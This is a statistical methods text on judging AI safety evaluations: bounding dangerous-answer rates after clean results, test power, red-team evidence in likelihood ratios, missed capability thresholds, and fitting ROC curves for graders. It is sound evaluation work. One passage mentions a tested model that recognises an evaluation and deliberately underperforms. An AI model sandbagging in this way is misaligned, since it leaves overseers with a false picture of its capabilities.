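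Manufacturers often require a confidence limit, rather than the estimate itself, to clear the threshold. An evaluator who mainly wants to avoid misses could similarly flag any model whose upper 95% confidence limit reaches 5. With 40 tasks and a standard deviation of 3, the evaluator would flag any model with an observed average of 4.22 or more. This rule would flag a model with a true average of 5 95% of the time, and one with a true average of 4.22 half the time.

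## What can be concluded when no positive case is seen

An evaluator with eight positive cases can at least draw an ROC curve, but an evaluator with none cannot, because sensitivity, the Youden index and the AUC all require positive cases. If several hundred prompts produce no dangerous answer, the evaluator can't estimate sensitivity but can still put an upper bound on how often the model gives dangerous answers to prompts of that kind.

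### The rule of three

Let p be the true share of dangerous answers. If the answers are independent, n of them are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 520 clean answers, the limit is about 0.58%, or one dangerous answer in 173. The same equation gave the 31% bound on the miss rate from eight positives, but here p is the rate of dangerous answers.

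The approximation works well in small samples. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, compared it with the exact limit for 20 patients and found 15% against 14%. They also applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% of operations to 12% in the smallest series. For very small samples, Richard Browne suggested 3/(n + 1.7) in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (2002), which is within about 1% of the exact limit for three or more trials.

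With graded scores, the evaluator counts flagged answers, and the grader may miss some dangerous ones. If the grader's sensitivity at the chosen threshold is s, a clean result limits p × s, so the limit on p itself is 3/(n × s). With 520 clean answers and a sensitivity of 7/8, the limit rises from 0.58% to 0.66%. If the sensitivity is 47%, the bottom of the exact interval for 7/8, the limit is 1.2%. If nobody has tested the grader on a dangerous answer, s could be close to zero, and a clean result sets no useful limit. An evaluator therefore needs some known positives from elsewhere even when the model under test produces none. Lowering the score threshold also makes a clean result more convincing, but some harmless answers will then reach it, and someone has to check each one.

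### When the cautious limit misleads

The upper limit is not an estimate of the rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, used an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand about contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make images clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new agent's risk. That is twelve times the old risk, but it is no reason to think the new agent is more dangerous. Winkler and his co-authors chose a prior centred on the old risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the expected risk was 0.022% and the 95% upper limit was 0.11%.

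These figures depend heavily on the prior. Even standard priors meant to express ignorance disagree when the count is zero. After ten trials with no positive case, the uniform prior gives an upper limit of 24%, while priors concentrated near 0 and 1 can give a limit arbitrarily close to zero. For an AI model, the closest equivalent to the old contrast agent is an earlier model's record. But a new model is usually meant to be more capable, so a prior centred on the earlier model's rate would be hard to defend. The rule of three avoids this problem because it does not use a prior.

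An upper limit chosen for caution can also have the opposite effect when it is used in a further calculation. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) discusses Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected one baby in 250,000. If the false-positive rate was zero, she certainly had it, but the paper shows that a rate of just 1 in 13,000 cuts the probability to 4.9%. The rule-of-three limit of 3/13,000 cuts it to 1.8%. Winkler and colleagues instead used 1/14,000, the average of a distribution that combined the 13,000 negatives with a prior based on advice from medical experts, and got 5.3%. The same problem can arise when a grader that has never raised a false alarm flags its first answer, because assuming the highest plausible false-positive rate makes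 that flag look less alarming than it is.

### Testing against a stated rate

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) treats a negative finding as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator states a success rate p₀ in advance, runs n independent trials and counts the successes. If a model with a true rate of p₀ would have less than a 5% chance of producing so few successes, the evaluator concludes that the tested model's true rate is below p₀.

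With no successes, that probability is (1 − p₀)ⁿ, and claiming that the rate is below 1% requires 299 trials without a success. But a single success would prevent that claim, and a model with a true rate of 0.1%, well below the limit, would have at least one success in 299 trials 26% of the time. A test that allows one success needs 473 trials, and the same model would pass it 92% of the time. Statisticians call this chance of reaching a correct conclusion the power of the test.

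Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a sequential version, based on the sequential probability ratio test. After each trial, the evaluator compares how probable the results so far are under two candidate success rates, and stops when the ratio of the two probabilities crosses an upper or lower limit. They report that when the model lacks the capability, this saves up to 40% of the trials on average without weakening the guarantees. The saving cannot apply to the 299-trial design, because a model with a success rate of exactly 1% has more than a 5% chance of producing no successes in any shorter run. It must come from larger designs, such as the one with 473 trials, which allow for successes and can stop early if none occur.

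Evaluators usually test for several capabilities, which gives them several chances to be wrong. If ten capabilities are all at the 1% limit and the ten tests are independent, the chance of at least one false all-clear is 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, which raises the requirement for each of ten capabilities from 299 clean trials to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer the Simes correction, a less strict method that compares the sorted test results with a rising series of cutoffs. An evaluator who claims only that all ten rates are below 1%, and drops the claim if any test fails, needs no correction, because a single capability at 1% would pass its own test only 5% of the time.

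Adding up separate upper limits, by contrast, overstates the total risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits compounds their pessimism. Suppose ten kinds of harm each produce no events in 300 independent trials. Each has an upper limit of 1%, so the limits add up to 10%. But if all ten rates were 1%, the probability of seeing no events at all would be about 1 in 10 trillion. Applying the equation behind the rule of three to all the trials together gives a limit of about 1% on the sum of the ten rates.

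When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data, they found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. This is plausible, because 100 trials with no positive case only support an upper limit of 3% on the rate. However, a capability threshold stated in words does not specify a rate, so a reader who infers a stricter rate from the same policy will find more evaluations underpowered.

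### How far a clean result should move an opinion

Bandana Kaur (2026) of APIsec Research Labs, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. The analysis, from July 2026, concerns red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. It compares two hypotheses, that the harm rate is an unacceptable p or that it is half of p, a reduction of the size that safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

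likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by this ratio gives the odds after the test. Kaur measures the evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds. For 520 clean prompts, the size of the public AdvBench set, and a p of 1%, the ratio is 0.073, or 3.78 bits. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 7% chance. If p is 0.1%, the ratio for the same 520 prompts is 0.77, or 0.375 bits, and the probability falls only from 50% to 44%, because a clean result would be unsurprising at either rate.

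The choice of half the rate for comparison matters less than one might expect. Comparing with a model that never gives a harmful answer only roughly doubles the evidence, to 7.5 bits and 0.75 bits.

If τ is the ratio that the evaluator wants to reach, solving for n gives

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)] ≈ −2 ln τ / p

The number of clean prompts therefore grows tenfold each time the harm becomes ten times rarer, as Kaur's figures show.

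| Reduction in the odds of the higher rate | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| 10 times (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| 100 times (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If 100,000 independent prompts is the most anyone can run, a test with no positive cases can halve the odds only when p is above about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, or one harmful answer in 72,000. Below that rate, no feasible benchmark is informative by this standard. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of weapon falls below it, because the rates are contested and largely unmeasured. The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption, and a limit ten times higher would lower the threshold tenfold.

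A single harmful answer among the 520 is sometimes stronger evidence than a clean result, but not always. When the higher rate, p, is 0.1%, one harmful answer provides 0.625 bits of evidence and a clean result provides 0.375. When p is 1%, one harmful answer favours the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to produce about five.

Kaur derives τ from the cost of a miss. Let L be how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Releasing the model is the better choice when the odds that it is unsafe, multiplied by L, are at most 1. Since those odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the ratio must be no greater than

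τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01 and the bottom row of the table applies. But with the same L, someone who puts the prior odds that the model is unsafe at 1 to 100 gets a τ of 1 and needs no test.

All of this assumes approximately independent trials, but tests often contain many prompts written from one template, so the answers cluster. In one of Kaur's illustrations, families of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 cut the effective sample to 29% of its nominal size, which would turn 520 prompts into about 150. The rule-of-three limit would then be roughly 2% instead of 0.58%. Kaur treats this adjustment as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

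The test prompts also have to resemble those the model will receive in use. If they don't, a test with no dangerous answers puts no upper bound on the harm rate in use, because dangerous answers might come from kinds of requests that the test hardly sampled. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

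### No evidence of a capability, and evidence that it is absent

A model that gives no dangerous answer in 10,000 trials may still be able to give one. It may have refused, the prompts may have been poorly written, or it may have lacked a tool that a determined user would supply. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes successes as lower bounds on capability, since the model can do at least this much and perhaps much more. Kaur reaches a similar conclusion with likelihood ratios. If a capable model shows its ability only under rare conditions, it is nearly as likely as an incapable model to give no dangerous answers, so the ratio stays close to 1. A reproduced success from a procedure that gives false positives 5% of the time has a ratio of 20.

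Failure to elicit a capability is good evidence that a model lacks it only if the test would probably have succeeded against a model that has it. Kaur's formula covers this case too, once the two harm rates are replaced by the chances that a whole red-team campaign succeeds against a dangerous model and against an acceptable one. A hundred prompts from one expert, each based on the last reply, count as one campaign. If, for illustration, the chances are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign gives 3.17 bits of evidence, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts at a p of 0.1%. If both are 90%, failure gives no evidence. To measure the chance of success against a dangerous model, the evaluator needs one or preferably several positive controls, which are models known to have the capability. Success against seven of eight such models would suggest 2.85 bits per failed campaign if the chance against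 an acceptable model is 10%, but at the bottom of the exact interval for 7/8 the figure is only 0.77. Results from the controls are also misleading if the model under test recognises the evaluation and deliberately underperforms while the controls do not.

Sometimes a capability can be ruled out without any trials. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the trivial example of GPT-2, an early language model that cannot process audio, as is clear from its design and training data. For most dangerous capabilities no such argument exists, and developers have to reason from tests that the model fails. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) treats this reasoning as conservative only if it includes a large margin of safety, since later additions, such as software that lets a model use tools, may make the model more capable. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI),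 a government body that tests AI models, holds that confidence that a model lacks a capability should fall as its test results approach the threshold.

### The highest level detected

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model that can in principle be used to set the size of that margin. It places all dangers on one scale of severity, say from 0 to 10, and estimates how dangerous an AI model is by the highest level that any test detects. It assumes that tests can miss a capability but never detect one that isn't there, so the estimate is never too high and is usually too low.

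Suppose a model has passed a threshold by some distance, the overshoot. Divide that stretch of the scale into thin slices, and let the tests for each slice detect the capability with probability r times its width. The evaluator fails to notice the crossing only if the tests for every slice fail. Multiplying those probabilities together gives exp(−r × overshoot), so with constant r

P(noticing the crossing) = 1 − exp(−r × overshoot)

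With r = 0.5, the chance is 39% when the model is one level past the threshold and 78% when it is three levels past. On average the estimate falls short of the true level by almost 1/r, or two levels, once the true level is well above zero. (Bova and colleagues call this bias positive, but their own definition, the average estimate minus the true level, makes it negative.)

Uneven testing makes a missed crossing more likely. In one of their scenarios, the threshold is at level 5 and r is 0.5 at every level, which leaves an 8% chance that the tests still miss the crossing when the model reaches level 10. If r drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests, that chance rises to about 40%. But an evaluator who puts all the testing effort above the threshold sees little of the model's approach to it.

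The model assumes that there are no false positives, that a single scale can rank every danger and that the tests fail independently of one another. The last assumption is doubtful when one cause, such as weak prompting, can make all the tests fail together. Bova and colleagues concede that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They considered published evaluations of scheming and of autonomous software work, but found it too difficult to infer r from them and did not fit the model to data.

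Even so, the formula implies that a margin would have to cover an overshoot of about 3/r for a 95% chance of noticing (the same 3 as in the rule of three). At r = 0.5 that is six levels, so an evaluator who wants to be 95% sure of a warning by the time a model reaches level 8 would have to set the alarm at level 2.

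## Fitting ROC curves to scores that are not normally distributed

When an evaluator has only a few positive cases, assuming a shape for the ROC curve can make up for some of the missing data. The empirical curve for the 48 invented answers has no points at false-positive rates between 0 and 2.5%. A smooth fitted curve gives a sensitivity at every rate, and the simplest ones use all 48 scores to estimate only two numbers. Scores far from a threshold therefore help to estimate the sensitivity at that threshold, which statisticians call borrowing strength. Dowd and colleagues describe adding structure as a trade-off between bias and variance. It makes the estimates steadier, but if the assumed structure is wrong, the estimates are wrong too, and more data won't correct them.

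### The binormal curve

By far the most common choice is the binormal model. In its plainest form, the negatives' scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the positives' scores follow another with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. Let Φ be the cumulative standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. A threshold with a false-positive rate of p lies −Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the negatives' mean, and working out the share of positives above that point gives

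sensitivity = Φ(a + b × Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate))

a = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ₁ and b = σ₀ / σ₁

AUC = Φ(a / √(1 + b²))

The parameter a measures how far apart the group means are, and b is the ratio of the groups' standard deviations. In the invented data the means are 1.425 and 6.25 and the standard deviations are 1.89 and 2.49, so a ≈ 1.94 and b ≈ 0.76. The fitted AUC is 0.938, close to the empirical AUC of 0.934.

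The fit also makes the choice of threshold less sensitive to changes in individual marks. When the grader lowered the mark of one dangerous answer from 4 to 3, the threshold with the highest Youden index in the sample rose from 4 to 5. On the fitted curve, it moves only from 3.77 to 3.73. Since the marks are whole numbers, both values flag every answer marked 4 or higher.

### Normal after a change of scale

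Nearly half of the harmless answers scored 0, so their scores are plainly not normal. This alone does not rule out the binormal model, because the ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores. According to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, the model assumes that some increasing transformation of the score makes it normal in both groups. The model can be fitted without knowing that transformation.

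Hanley (1996), in *The Use of the 'Binormal' Model for Parametric ROC Analysis*, set out to dispel the misunderstanding, having found it in several papers on laboratory tests. He took pairs of distributions that were far from normal, including exponential and beta distributions, and moved each pair to a scale on which the negatives were exactly normal. On that scale the positives looked close to normal as well. He judged this by eye, and his published examples have AUCs of only 0.6 and 0.8, but a calculation supports him even at low false-positive rates. Two exponential distributions with an AUC of 0.8 have the curve

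sensitivity = (false-positive rate)^0.25

A binormal curve that matches this one at false-positive rates of 50% and 10% gives a sensitivity of 15% at a rate of 0.1%, where the true sensitivity is 18%. So the binormal family is flexible enough for many skewed scores, if the evaluator can find the right a and b.

Changing the scale of the scores does not change the ROC curve, but it does change the threshold, which is a number on the raw scale. The threshold with a false-positive rate of p is the raw score that a share p of the negatives reach or exceed. Inácio and colleagues convert a point on the curve back into a threshold with the formula F₀⁻¹(1 − p), where F₀ is the cumulative distribution of the negatives' raw scores.

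Suppose the logarithms of the harmless scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the logarithms of the dangerous scores are normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The ROC curve is then exactly binormal, with a = 2 and b = 1. The correct 1% threshold is 10.2, meaning that 1% of harmless answers score above it. An evaluator who fits a normal distribution to the raw harmless scores would put the threshold at 6.7, even with unlimited data, and 2.9% of harmless answers score above 6.7.

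An evaluator also cannot recover the score distributions from the ROC curve alone. Dowd and colleagues construct a case in which the negatives' scores are exponential and the curve is still exactly binormal. Gneiting and Vogel prove more generally that the curve determines the two groups' distributions only when combined with the prevalence and the pooled distribution of all scores. This affects the choice of threshold. Ghosal (2024), in *Impact of methodological assumptions and covariates on the cutoff estimation*, writes the Youden rule and three others as functions of the two raw score distributions, so each rule can select a different threshold when the analyst fits a different model. Ghosal notes that earlier comparisons of such rules had overlooked this.

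### A threshold that promises 1% false positives

The invented data show how a good AUC can accompany a doubtful threshold. With a mean of 1.425 and a standard deviation of 1.89, the normal distribution fitted to the harmless answers puts the 1% threshold at

1.425 + 2.326 × 1.893 = 5.83

The evaluator would therefore flag answers that score 6 or more. Two of the 40 harmless answers score that high (one 6 and one 8), so the observed false-alarm rate is 5% instead of the expected 1%. If 1% of answers in use are dangerous, 10,000 answers would produce 99 false alarms at the expected rate and 495 at the observed rate. With the observed sensitivity of 5/8, 39% of flagged answers would be dangerous at the expected false-alarm rate and 11% at the observed one.

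The fitted AUC did not reveal this. It averages over all false-positive rates, so a mistake about the highest-scoring few per cent of harmless answers hardly affects it.

This sample is not enough to rule out a rate of 1%, however. The exact 95% interval for 2 out of 40 runs from about 0.6% to 17%. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 40 harmless answers would contain two or more flagged ones about 6% of the time.

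The bottom of the scale provides better evidence against the fitted distribution. The fitted distribution puts 23% of harmless answers below 0, where no marks are possible, while 18 of the 40 harmless answers scored exactly 0. This doesn't prove that the upper tail is also wrong, but it removes any reason to trust a figure based only on the normal formula.

### Maximum likelihood for ordered marks

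No transformation can spread 18 identical zeros into a smooth bell shape. The usual solution is to treat each mark as a coarse record of a hidden impression that varies continuously. Donald Dorfman and Edward Alf published the standard method for estimating such a model from ratings in 1969. The grader gives the lowest mark when the impression falls below a first cutpoint t₁, the next mark when it falls between t₁ and t₂, and so on. If the impressions are normal in both groups, and the negatives' impressions have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then

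P(grade k | negative) = Φ(tₖ) − Φ(tₖ₋₁)

P(grade k | positive) = Φ(b × tₖ − a) − Φ(b × tₖ₋₁ − a)

where t₀ is minus infinity and the last cutpoint is plus infinity. Maximum likelihood chooses the values of a, b and the cutpoints that make the observed marks most probable. Stata's *rocfit*, a command in a widely used statistics program, fits this model and requires only that higher marks indicate higher risk.

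The zeros no longer cause a problem, because they only mean that the first cutpoint lies a little below the average impression of the harmless cases. The method also estimates a false-positive rate for each mark, without assuming that the marks are equally far apart. For laboratory tests with continuous results, Metz's LABROC program ranks the results, groups them into as many categories as possible and fits the same model. Hanley recommends this over searching for the right transformation, because samples are rarely large enough to show which one is right.

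The invented data use ten different grades, so the model has eleven unknowns (nine cutpoints plus a and b) to estimate from 48 answers. The harmless answers also help estimate the cutpoints, but estimating b requires knowing how widely the dangerous answers' scores are spread, and only eight answers provide information about that. If the scores were normal, the 95% interval for b computed from the raw standard deviations would run from about 0.4 to 1.2.

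Grouping the marks shows that the data constrain b only weakly. With three groups, the model has four unknowns (two cutpoints, a and b) and the data supply four independent proportions, so the fit is exact and can be solved by hand. If the groups are 0–2, 3–5 and 6–10, the curve must pass through the empirical points for thresholds 3 and 6, which gives a = 1.86, b = 0.94 and an AUC of 0.912. If the groups are 0–3, 4–5 and 6–10, it must pass through the points for thresholds 4 and 6, which gives a = 3.09, b = 1.68 and an AUC of 0.943. The second grouping differs only in moving four harmless answers with a mark of 3 from the middle group to the bottom one, yet b nearly doubles while the AUC changes little.

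### When the fit degenerates

With so few positives, some points of the empirical curve usually lie on the edges of the plot, where the true positive rate or the false positive rate is 0 or 1. If all the points lie on the edges, the likelihood has no sensible maximum.

Suppose the grader's marks are sorted into three reasonable-looking groups, "harmless" (0–1), "unclear" (2–8) and "dangerous" (9–10). The bottom group contains no dangerous answers, and the top group contains no harmless ones. The two points of the curve are then (0, 0.25) on the left edge and (0.35, 1) on the top edge. The fitted curve gets closer to both points as a increases, so the software pushes a towards infinity and the AUC towards 1. It reports a perfect grader, even though the middle group contains six dangerous answers and fourteen harmless ones. Joining the same two points to the corners with straight lines gives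 an AUC of 0.87.

*Degenerate ROC curves*, a chapter of an online textbook on medical imaging, works through a case with only one ROC point. A reader rates 100 diseased and 100 healthy patients. The disease is obvious in 75 of the diseased patients, who get the top rating. The other 25 look healthy and get the bottom rating, as do all the healthy patients. The single point is (0, 0.75). A binormal curve with b = 0 and a = 0.67 passes through it exactly, running up the left edge to 0.75, straight across to the right edge and then up. Curves that run up the left edge to 0.9 or to the top corner before turning also pass through it exactly. The three curves have AUCs of 0.75, 0.9 and 1.

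The lowest of these is too low, because the reader could flag some of the remaining patients at random, which would produce points on the straight line from (0, 0.75) to the top right corner. The area under that line is 0.875, so even guessing guarantees an AUC of at least that much.

The reader in this example did nothing wrong, since marking an obvious case as merely "probable" would be a mistake. Likewise, a grader who sees nothing dangerous in an answer should give it a 0, even if that makes the curve harder to fit. Asking graders to spread their marks over the whole scale, which is a common response, can therefore lead to wrong scores.

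Readers often can't tell how much of a published curve is extrapolation. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review of 51 imaging studies, found that 30 printed a curve, and 26 of those showed only the smoothed version without the data points.

### Hooks

A binormal curve can also dip below the diagonal, where flagging cases by their score is worse than flagging them at random. Statisticians call the dip a hook. Hughes (2020), in *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, gives a formula for where the curve crosses the diagonal. In terms of a and b, the false-positive rate at the crossing is

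Φ(a / (1 − b))

With a = 1 and b = 1.6, the ROC curve crosses the chance line at a false-positive rate of Φ(−1.67), or 4.8%. Below that rate the grader does worse than chance, even though its AUC is 0.70. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the sensitivity is only 0.3%, so a harmless answer would be about three times as likely as a dangerous one to be flagged.

This happens because b above 1 means that the harmless scores are more spread out than the dangerous ones, so scores far enough up the scale come mostly from harmless answers. The slope of the curve at each score is the likelihood ratio of positives to negatives. It peaks before the crossing, at the score that 15% of harmless answers exceed, and any higher score is weaker evidence of danger.

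If b is below 1, the hook is at the other end, close to a false-positive rate of 100%. Hanley notes that positives usually vary more than negatives. This hook is harmless to someone screening out false alarms, but an evaluator who must not miss any positives might want a threshold near that end and should check where the curve crosses the diagonal. In the invented data, with a = 1.94 and b = 0.76, the crossing is too close to the corner to matter.

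A curve without hooks is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. Medical statisticians call such a curve "proper". Gneiting and Vogel prove that a curve is concave exactly when a higher score never makes danger less probable, a condition they insist on. They quote Pesce and colleagues, who consider it irrational, and in medicine unethical, to directly use a score that violates this condition.

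Few analysts believe that hooks are real. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) attributes dents in the empirical curve for radiologists' ratings on a ten-point scale to finite samples. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* reports Pan and Metz's observation that binormal curves fitted to reliable data don't have hooks. That is a good reason to rule hooks out when there are only eight positives, but real ones are still possible. Inácio and colleagues point out that for some medical tests, very low results indicate disease as well as very high ones. A dangerous answer in coded language would have a similar effect if the grader took it for nonsense and marked it 0.

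### Removing the hook by adding a constraint

A binormal curve is concave only if b = 1, so the simplest remedy is to fix b at 1. This restricts the curve more than other remedies do, because it leaves only one parameter to fit and forces the curve to be symmetric about the diagonal from the plot's top left to its bottom right.

| Remedy | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Equal-variance binormal | Both groups have the same spread on the hidden scale |
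| Proper binormal | The marks rise with the likelihood ratio of two normal distributions |
| Bigamma | Both groups follow gamma distributions with the same shape |
| Contaminated binormal | Some positives look exactly like negatives, and the rest are shifted upwards |
| Beta curve | The curve is the cumulative distribution of a beta distribution, with limits on its parameters |
| Concave mixture | The curve is concave |
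| Priors on a and b | No values are forbidden, but those that produce hooks are improbable |

In the proper binormal model of Metz and Pan, the grader's hidden impressions still follow two normal distributions, each with its own spread, but the marks rise with the likelihood ratio of the impression instead of the impression itself. For a = 1 and b = 1.6, the highest marks would go to impressions near the peak of the ratio, and the sensitivity at a false-positive rate of 1% would be 2.2% instead of 0.3%. Because the model assumes that the grader already marks this way, it does not correct an existing set of marks in which high scores are weaker evidence of danger than middling ones.

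The bigamma model of Dorfman and colleagues uses gamma distributions, which are skewed and start at zero. If both groups have the same shape k and differ only in scale, with φ₀ for the negatives and φ₁ for the positives, the likelihood ratio is proportional to

exp(score × (1/φ₀ − 1/φ₁))

which always rises as long as φ₁ is larger. With k = 1 the distributions are exponential, and the curve is a simple power of the false-positive rate, as in the example with an AUC of 0.8. The shared shape is a strong assumption, and a sample of eight can't test it.

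The contaminated binormal model has the most natural interpretation for dangerous answers. The grader recognises a share v of them, whose impressions are normal and shifted upwards by m, and does not notice the rest, which look the same as harmless answers:

sensitivity = (1 − v) × false-positive rate + v × Φ(m + Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate))

For the textbook's example, the fit gives v = 0.75 and an infinite m, so the fitted curve is the straight line, with an area of 0.875 under it. The chapter's reason for choosing the lowest performance consistent with the data is that this value is unique, whereas any higher value would be arbitrary. Choosing the lowest value is also cautious when evaluating a grader of dangerous answers.

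Gneiting and Vogel fit a formula directly to the ROC curve instead of modeling the score distributions. Their beta curve is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and its AUC is β/(α + β). The similarly named bibeta model instead gives the scores in each group a beta distribution. To make the beta curve concave, they require α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 2 − α. This is stricter than necessary, because the curve's slope, which is the beta density, never increases when α ≤ 1 and β ≥ 1. On four real data sets, forcing concavity worsened the fit of the binormal curve more than that of the beta curve.

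Gneiting and Vogel also offer a version whose curve starts with a vertical edge, for positives that score higher than any negative could. In the invented data, two of the eight dangerous answers scored 9 and no harmless one did, which suggests an edge of height 0.25. But such an edge implies a sensitivity of at least 25% at any false-positive rate, however small, and 40 harmless answers can't establish that none will ever score 9. Gneiting and Vogel advise against using this version routinely and want a reason from the subject matter first. Their models are also meant for continuous scores, not marks with many ties.

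The weakest constraint is to require only that the ROC curve be concave. Ghosal and Chen (2024), in *A placement-value based approach to concave ROC analysis*, compute a placement value for each positive, which is the share of negatives that score higher than it. The ROC curve is the cumulative distribution of these values. It is concave exactly when each value has the same distribution as W × V, where V is uniform between 0 and 1 and W is an independent random variable between 0 and 1. The analyst can give W a flexible distribution, and the AUC is 1 minus half the mean of W.

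Ghosal and Chen fitted five models to a blood marker in 90 patients with pancreatic cancer and 51 people without it. The AUCs ranged from 0.855 to 0.900. The 95% interval was 0.883 to 0.917 for the proper binormal model and 0.803 to 0.903 for the most flexible concave one. Much of the first model's precision therefore came from its assumptions. Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because Ghosal and Chen report 0.842 to 0.899 for the ordinary binormal model, whereas Hanley and McNeil's formula gives roughly 0.82 to 0.93 for the same estimate and group sizes.

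A Bayesian analyst can keep the binormal curve and use an informative prior to discourage hooks. Ghosal's priors are too vague to do this. Each mean has a normal prior with a variance of 100 and each variance has a similarly uninformative one, which leaves b almost free. A prior centred on 1 that puts b between 0.68 and 1.48 with 95% probability would make large hooks unlikely. With eight positives, it would also have about twice the weight of the data and move the estimate of b from 0.76 to roughly 0.9. The evaluator would need to justify that prior, for example by showing that many earlier graders had similar spreads.

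All these remedies give a reasonable curve, but they don't determine its height at low false-positive rates. The table below compares five curves for the invented data. The last two each have a single parameter, chosen to match the empirical AUC.

| Curve | AUC | Sensitivity at 10% false positives | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binormal from means and standard deviations (b = 0.76) | 0.938 | 83% | 57% | 34% |
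| Binormal, marks grouped 0–2, 3–5, 6–10 (b = 0.94) | 0.912 | 74% | 38% | 15% |
| Binormal, marks grouped 0–3, 4–5, 6–10 (b = 1.68) | 0.943 | 82% | 20% | 2% |
| Binormal with b fixed at 1 | 0.934 | 80% | 42% | 17% |
| Bigamma with k = 1 | 0.934 | 85% | 72% | 62% |

The curves' true-positive rates differ by about ten percentage points at a false-positive rate of 10%, where the data provide some information, but range from 2% to 62% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. None of the five curves has a visible hook, and even the one with b = 1.68 falls below the diagonal only at false-positive rates under about 0.0003%. Smoothing the scores without a fixed formula, as with the kernel and log-concave estimates in *Smooth ROC curve estimation via Bernstein polynomials*, does not add any data at 0.1%.

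### Fitting only the upper tail of the negatives

An evaluator who only wants a threshold with a low false-positive rate doesn't need the whole curve. The threshold depends on the highest-scoring harmless answers, and extreme-value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, deals with just such tails. For a wide range of continuous distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level u approximately follow one family, the generalised Pareto distribution:

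P(score > u + y | score > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

Here s sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/s), an exponential tail, and if ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite maximum. The analyst estimates s and ξ from the exceedances and uses them to calculate the score that 1% or 0.1% of negatives should exceed. The result assumes that the cases are independent, that u is high enough for the approximation to hold, that enough cases lie above u, and that the tail continues smoothly beyond the data.

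In the invented data, five harmless answers scored above 3, namely 4, 4, 5, 6 and 8. That is too few to estimate ξ, so take the exponential tail. The average excess over 3 is 2.4, and the 1% threshold is

3 + 2.4 × ln(0.125 / 0.01) = 9.1

so the evaluator would flag only answers that score 10. But in whole marks, "above 3" could equally mean above 3.5. The same five answers then have an average excess of 1.9, and the threshold is 8.3, so the evaluator would flag a 9 as well. The first threshold catches none of the eight dangerous answers and the second catches two. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the two thresholds are 14.6 and 12.7, on a scale that stops at 10.

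More data would not fix this, because the theory is about continuous scores. Among cases that reach a given score, the chance of going no higher must shrink towards zero as the score rises. Whole-number marks break this condition if, for example, a third of the harmless answers that reach each mark go no higher. A maximum score of 10 also breaks it, because every answer that reaches 10 stops there. If 2% of harmless answers get a 10, any threshold low enough to flag a 10 has a false-positive rate of at least 2%.

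Harmless answers are usually easy to collect, so an evaluator can often measure the false-positive rate instead of extrapolating. If 10 of 1,000 independent harmless answers reach a threshold fixed in advance, the exact 95% interval for its false-positive rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, whatever the distribution of the scores. Sensitivity at that threshold must still be estimated from the dangerous answers. At a threshold of 6, the grader caught five of the eight dangerous answers, which gives an exact 95% interval for sensitivity of 24% to 91%.

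## Simulations in which the true curve is known

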